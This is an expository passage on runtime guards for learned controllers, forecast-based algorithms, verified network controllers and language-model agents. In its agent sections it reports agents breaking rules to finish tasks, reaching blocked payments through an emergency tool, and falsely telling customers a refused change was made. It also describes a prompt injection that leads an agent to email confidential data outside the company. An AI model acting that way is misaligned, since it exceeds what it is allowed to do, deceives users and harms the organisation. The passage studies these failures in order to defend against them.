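Strict guards can also make a system worse at its task. In Snake, a shield that blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk of collision sometimes kept the snake away from its apples, which gave the rival time to collect its own. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guard trained without one part of the method still worked but was too restrictive, and control got worse. A safety record would not reveal either problem, so engineers also need to measure how often the system finishes its task and how long it takes.

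A network can also become too cautious without a guard. In another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the learner had to cross a grid patrolled by robots. Without a guard, it learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach. It lost one point per step and scored −100, although the best possible strategy scored 991.

### When dependence matters

The network's dependence on the guard makes a crash more likely when one of the guard's assumptions fails, though it doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, because the proof doesn't rely on the network. Suppose an assumption fails on one trip in 10,000, and the network driving alone would crash on one trip in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur on one trip in a million. If the network always crashes without the guard, both occur on one trip in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

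The danger is greatest when the guard has no safety proof. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system in which the guard is itself a learned network and the task reward contains no safety term. The paper states that its safety result doesn't cover the deployed guard, because the learned version is only an approximation. If that guard makes a mistake, the controller's training has done little to make the requested action safe.

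Even a careful network may not provide a second, independent layer of protection. The careful network in our example learned to brake exactly where the guard would. If the brakes were wet, and so weaker than the guard assumes, both would brake too late. A network trained with override penalties learns where the guard's limit is, including any error in that limit. Neural Simplex has the same weakness if its simulator uses the guard's model.

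Varied training conditions can make the network less dependent on the guard's assumptions. When Haroon and colleagues made the pendulum 30% lighter than the guard's model assumed, the guard overrode the original network on 30% of steps. It never overrode a network that had trained with many different masses. The varied training didn't help when the pendulum was 30% heavier; the guard overrode the original network on about 5% of steps and the other on about 6%. For our car, the equivalent would be to vary the strength of the brakes in a simulator, then test the trained network there with the guard switched off.

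## Do guards work for software without a physical model?

The guard on our car can reject a command because equations predict where the car will be half a second later. Software often depends on things that no equation predicts, such as how long a company will need a server, how much traffic other people will send over a network link, or what a customer will write in an email. A guard can still limit the harm a learned component does in these settings, but its guarantee has to rest on something else that designers know for certain, such as a price or a company rule.

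### Renting or buying with an unreliable forecast

Suppose a company can rent a server for $1 a day or buy one for $100, and doesn't know how long it will need it. With hindsight, the cheapest choice is to buy on the first day if the need lasts at least 100 days, and to rent otherwise. Without a forecast, the company can rent for 99 days and buy on the 100th. It then never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no deterministic rule can guarantee better.

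Now suppose a learned model forecasts the number of days. If the company follows the forecast, it pays the minimum whenever the forecast is right. But if the model forecasts 50 days and the need lasts 10,000, the company pays $10,000 in rent instead of $100.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) avoids this by letting the forecast change only the day of purchase. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1, where a lower number means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the company buys on day 100λ. If it is shorter, the company waits until day 100/λ to buy. With λ = 0.5, those are days 50 and 200.

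| Forecast | Actual need | Company pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 300 days | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 80 days | $80 | $80 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 300 days | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

In general, the company pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest cost if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong, which here means 1.5 and 3. If the purchase price is b, then after a correct long forecast the company pays up to λb in rent and then b, when b alone would have been enough. A wrong long forecast is worst if the need ends on the day of purchase, because the company has paid λb + b when λb in rent would have been enough. After a short forecast, the company pays at most b/λ + b when b would have been enough, which is also 1 + 1/λ times the lowest cost.

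Trusting the forecast more makes its mistakes more expensive. With λ = 0.1, the two limits are 1.1 and 11. As λ approaches 1, both approach 2, the limit without a forecast. Choosing the purchase day at random improves the trade-off. For our server and λ = 0.5, the limits on the average cost are about 1.27 and 2.61. The 2018 paper claimed a slightly lower worst-case limit for this randomized version, but the correction withdrew that claim.

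Like the Simplex proof, this proof assumes nothing about the learned component. It works because the prices are known and a purchase ends the expense, so the limits would no longer hold if the server could break down after purchase. The limits also concern spending, and a guarantee of at most three times the minimum would offer little reassurance if it applied to accidents instead.

### A learned controller on top of a hand-written one

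A computer sending a file over the internet has to limit how much data is in transit at once. This limit is called the congestion window. If the window is too large, queues build up along the route and packets get delayed or lost, and if it is too small, some capacity goes unused. The sender can't see the link's capacity or how much data other senders will transmit, so it has to infer these from delays and losses.

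TCP Cubic, a widely used hand-written protocol, treats lost packets as the main sign of congestion. Orca adds a neural network that periodically rescales Cubic's window:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1

If Cubic suggests 100 packets, the neural network can choose anything from 25 to 400. This range doesn't limit the loss of performance in the way that λ does for a forecast, because each decision affects the next. If Cubic continues from the window that the neural network set, two successive cuts to a quarter reduce the window to a sixteenth of its original size.

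Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found in *C3* that Orca can get stuck in this way. On one emulated link with low delays, Cubic kept raising the window above 100 packets and the neural network kept pulling it back below 50, so the sending rate stayed low for a long time. On another link, random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca leave much of the capacity unused.

### What verifiers found in network controllers

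*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents a verifier called whiRL and applies it to Aurora, in which a neural network adjusts the sending rate without a hand-written protocol underneath. To check behaviour over several steps, whiRL joins copies of the network so that the output of one affects the input of the next. To find a failure that could last forever, it searches for a loop of bad states.

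| Requirement for Aurora | Result |
|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, don't keep the same rate forever | No violation in loops of up to 10 steps |
| In excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violated: the rate falls to the minimum and stays there |
| When at least half the packets are lost, lower the rate at once | Violated: the rate stays the same |
| When at least half the packets keep getting lost, eventually lower the rate | No violation in loops of up to 8 steps; longer searches ran out of time |

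The researchers also checked Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality for streamed video. They found cases where it would play all but the opening seconds of a video, up to 36 seconds long, at the lowest quality, even though data was arriving faster than the video played. They suspect the training reward penalised interruptions too heavily. In the runs they checked, Pensieve never stuck to high quality on a poor connection. Eliyahu and colleagues had to alter and retrain Aurora's network to suit the verifier, and caution that the original systems might behave differently or have manual overrides.

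*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a later version of the tool. This version proved, for runs of any length, that a retrained Aurora eventually raises its rate in good conditions and lowers it in bad ones. The second failure in the table is therefore not an inevitable result of Aurora's design.

These checks start from particular conditions chosen by an engineer. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead checked Aurora over wide ranges of its nine inputs. One of their three requirements was that Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down when a slightly larger share of packets gets through. Aurora met all three over 70% of each input's range and violated all three over the full range. With nine inputs, the 70% ranges cover only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the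 possible combinations, although ordinary traffic may fall mostly within that part. An engineer could let Aurora run inside the verified range and hand over to Cubic outside it.

The same researchers found a more extreme fault in a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. A change of 0.001 in its inputs raised one group's share from 3 to 29 of about 30 units.

### Training for provable behaviour

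Yang and colleagues' remedy, since renamed *Canopy*, uses a verifier during training. Two of its rules are that the window must not grow when recent delays have all been high and must not shrink when they have all been low. At each step, the verifier passes a range of delays through the network and calculates a range that contains every possible change in the window. The score is the fraction of this range that the rule allows. If delays are high and the change could be anywhere from −30 to +10 packets, three quarters of the range is allowed and the score is 0.75. A pass-or-fail score would give the network little to learn from, because the network would nearly always fail early in training.

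In the best version, this score made up a quarter of the reward and Orca's usual performance measure made up the rest. The verifier could then prove that the network followed the high-delay rule at 50–66% of time steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for Orca, and the low-delay rule at 62–71% of steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often. A separate network trained to tolerate 5% errors in the delay reading provably did so at 44–70% of steps, compared with under 5% for Orca.

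The 95th-percentile queueing delay, which only 5% of measurements exceed, was also 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. Use of the available capacity was similar.

Even so, the proofs fail at a large minority of steps, and each proof varies only the delay while holding the other measurements at their observed values. A simple guard could ensure full compliance with the two rules about delay by keeping the old window whenever the neural network would change it in the forbidden direction. The rule about measurement errors is harder to enforce this way, because it concerns what the neural network would have done with a different reading. A sender that obeys all these rules may still be slow or take more than its share of a link, since none of them describes the communications network as a whole.

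### How often language-model agents break rules

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that might read a file, send an email or issue a refund. Developers usually give the agent its rules in plain language, and it doesn't always follow them.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 open models would break a rule to finish a task, over 13,968 runs. Each model worked in a simulated organisation with staff, documents and office tools. In every task with a rule, the model could finish only by breaking it. For example, if a payment needed two signatures and had only one, the model could stop and report the problem or pay anyway.

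| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken | Rule broken when the agent was pressed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task, plus up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Under pressure, the violation rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. In 98.3% of these violations, the agent had already opened the relevant section, so ignorance wasn't the main cause. These results show that giving an agent a rule to read doesn't reliably enforce it. They don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every task forced a conflict.

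### A rule for refunds

A guard can check each tool call before it takes effect. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Their own example makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A shop could limit refunds in the same format:

```
rule @large_refund
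trigger IssueRefund
check amount_over_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to issue a refund, AgentSpec pauses it and runs the function amount_over_100. An $80 refund goes through, but if the refund is $240, a person has to approve or cancel it. The function is ordinary code that compares two numbers, so a persuasive email from a customer can't change its result.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or prompt the language model for another action. Prompting the model again may help, but it doesn't guarantee a safe result because the untrusted component still makes the decision. Stopping is often a better fallback for software than for an aircraft because it can leave things unchanged. For example, refusing a refund leaves the shop's accounts as they were. Stopping can still do harm if the agent is halfway through a job, such as moving a database.

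Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent:

- **Code.** They gave an agent risky programming tasks in 25 categories. In two categories, its programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the misses were in a single category, programs that leak secrets through side channels such as timing.
- **Household robots.** The share of dangerous instructions that a simulated robot carried out fell to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 79% for breaking or dropping things. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
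- **Driving.** A simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

The researchers wrote the rules for code and robots from descriptions of the risks in the tests, and took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The results show that the language can express useful rules and that the software enforces them, but they don't show that people would think of the right rules in advance. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught 87% of the risky code and about 71% of the robot's dangerous tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

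### When each call is permitted but the sequence isn't

An agent could refund $240 by issuing three refunds of $80, each of which passes the rule above. To prevent this, the condition has to add up all refunds on the order, which AgentSpec allows, but somebody has to foresee the problem.

The agent may also have another route to the same result. Lee and colleagues examined a sample of 178 violations and found that the most common method, used in 52 cases, was to use an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. A rule on IssueRefund doesn't stop the agent from sending the money if it can also call EmergencyPayment, so the guard has to cover every tool that can move money.

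Attackers can also exploit sequences of actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and writes an email, each of which is a normal action in an office.

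The FORGE system records which earlier messages and files could have influenced each action. A rule then blocks any external email that depends on both an untrusted source and confidential data. FORGE can follow this influence through any number of intermediate steps, so copying the data into a summary first doesn't get around the rule.

As in Simplex, the guarantee covers any agent, including one under an attacker's control. It holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are true, and the rules express what the user wants. Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules permit.

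*Sapien* (2026) describes a stricter design that lists the permitted sequences instead of the forbidden ones. It allows a call only if the whole history up to that point could begin a permitted sequence. This blocks unforeseen tricks, but also legitimate ways of working that nobody listed.

Rules that are too general can also block harmless work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules about whole sequences of actions, using recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in the first paper raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, if a person had to review each alarm, a shop with 1,000 harmless requests a day would need almost 300 reviews a day.

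### Telling the agent what to do next

Blocking a call doesn't help the agent finish its task, and the agent may repeat the call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the kind of game-based shield described earlier. Its example is a company manual for business trips. The agent must check the distance before it books, may not fly if the trip is under 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seats left.

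Language models translate the manual into formal rules once, before the shield is used. In the game, the agent plays against its tools, whose replies it can't control. A call counts as unsafe if it would leave the agent no permitted way to finish.

If the agent tries to book a train without checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished before every required step is done. When developers have access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, MENTOR can set the probability of a forbidden call's name to zero, so the agent can't write it. This helped Llama 3.1, a weak model that often failed to act on written advice.

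The table shows how often the open model Gemma 4 completed a task correctly in all five attempts. Progent uses a language model to write restrictions during the task, and ordinary software then enforces them. DynaGuard uses a language model to judge each call.

| Guard | Company operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
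| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

MENTOR did best by a clear margin. It also raised GPT-5.4 mini's retail score from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be chance.

A score of 40% is still far from the certainty of a Simplex proof, partly because an agent can obey every rule and still fail to finish the task. The guard also contains unproved parts. The researchers acknowledge that their tests of the translated rules don't prove that the rules match the manual. A language model must also turn the user's request and some tool replies into facts that the rules can use. If it misreads a reply of "about 450 km" as more than 500 km, the shield will correctly apply its rules and permit a forbidden flight.

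### What a permitted call doesn't guarantee

Some rules depend on facts that don't appear in the conversation. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, but only the security team's database shows which accounts those are. Neither the agent nor a guard that reads only the call can then tell that an $80 refund to such an account is forbidden. A software guard needs access to the right database, as a car's guard needs a reliable sensor. Wu and Gong (2026) built a test from such cases in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. A filter that examined only the content of the agent's actions scored 68.8% against labels that people had checked. Their own guard, which could also consult the relevant facts about the organisation, did substantially better.

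Even with all the facts, a guard checks only whether an action is permitted, not whether it is what the user meant. For example, a customer might return a jacket and the agent might refund the trousers from the same order. If the amount is under the limit and the account is in good standing, the guard permits the call. A rule could require the refunded item to match the return record, and a shop should probably have one. But for an open-ended request such as "sort out this customer's complaint", nobody can write a condition that is true exactly when the agent has done what the user meant. This is the same specification problem as with the car that obeys every RSS rule and still passes a school bus.

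A guard on tool calls also doesn't control what the agent tells people. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the guard refuses a change and the agent then tells the customer the change was made. In one of its tasks, a customer writes in a support ticket that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's notes show that they refused it. An agent that believes the ticket may promise the credit without calling any payment tool. A shop can reduce this risk by having the payment system, instead of the agent, write every message that confirms a refund or credit.
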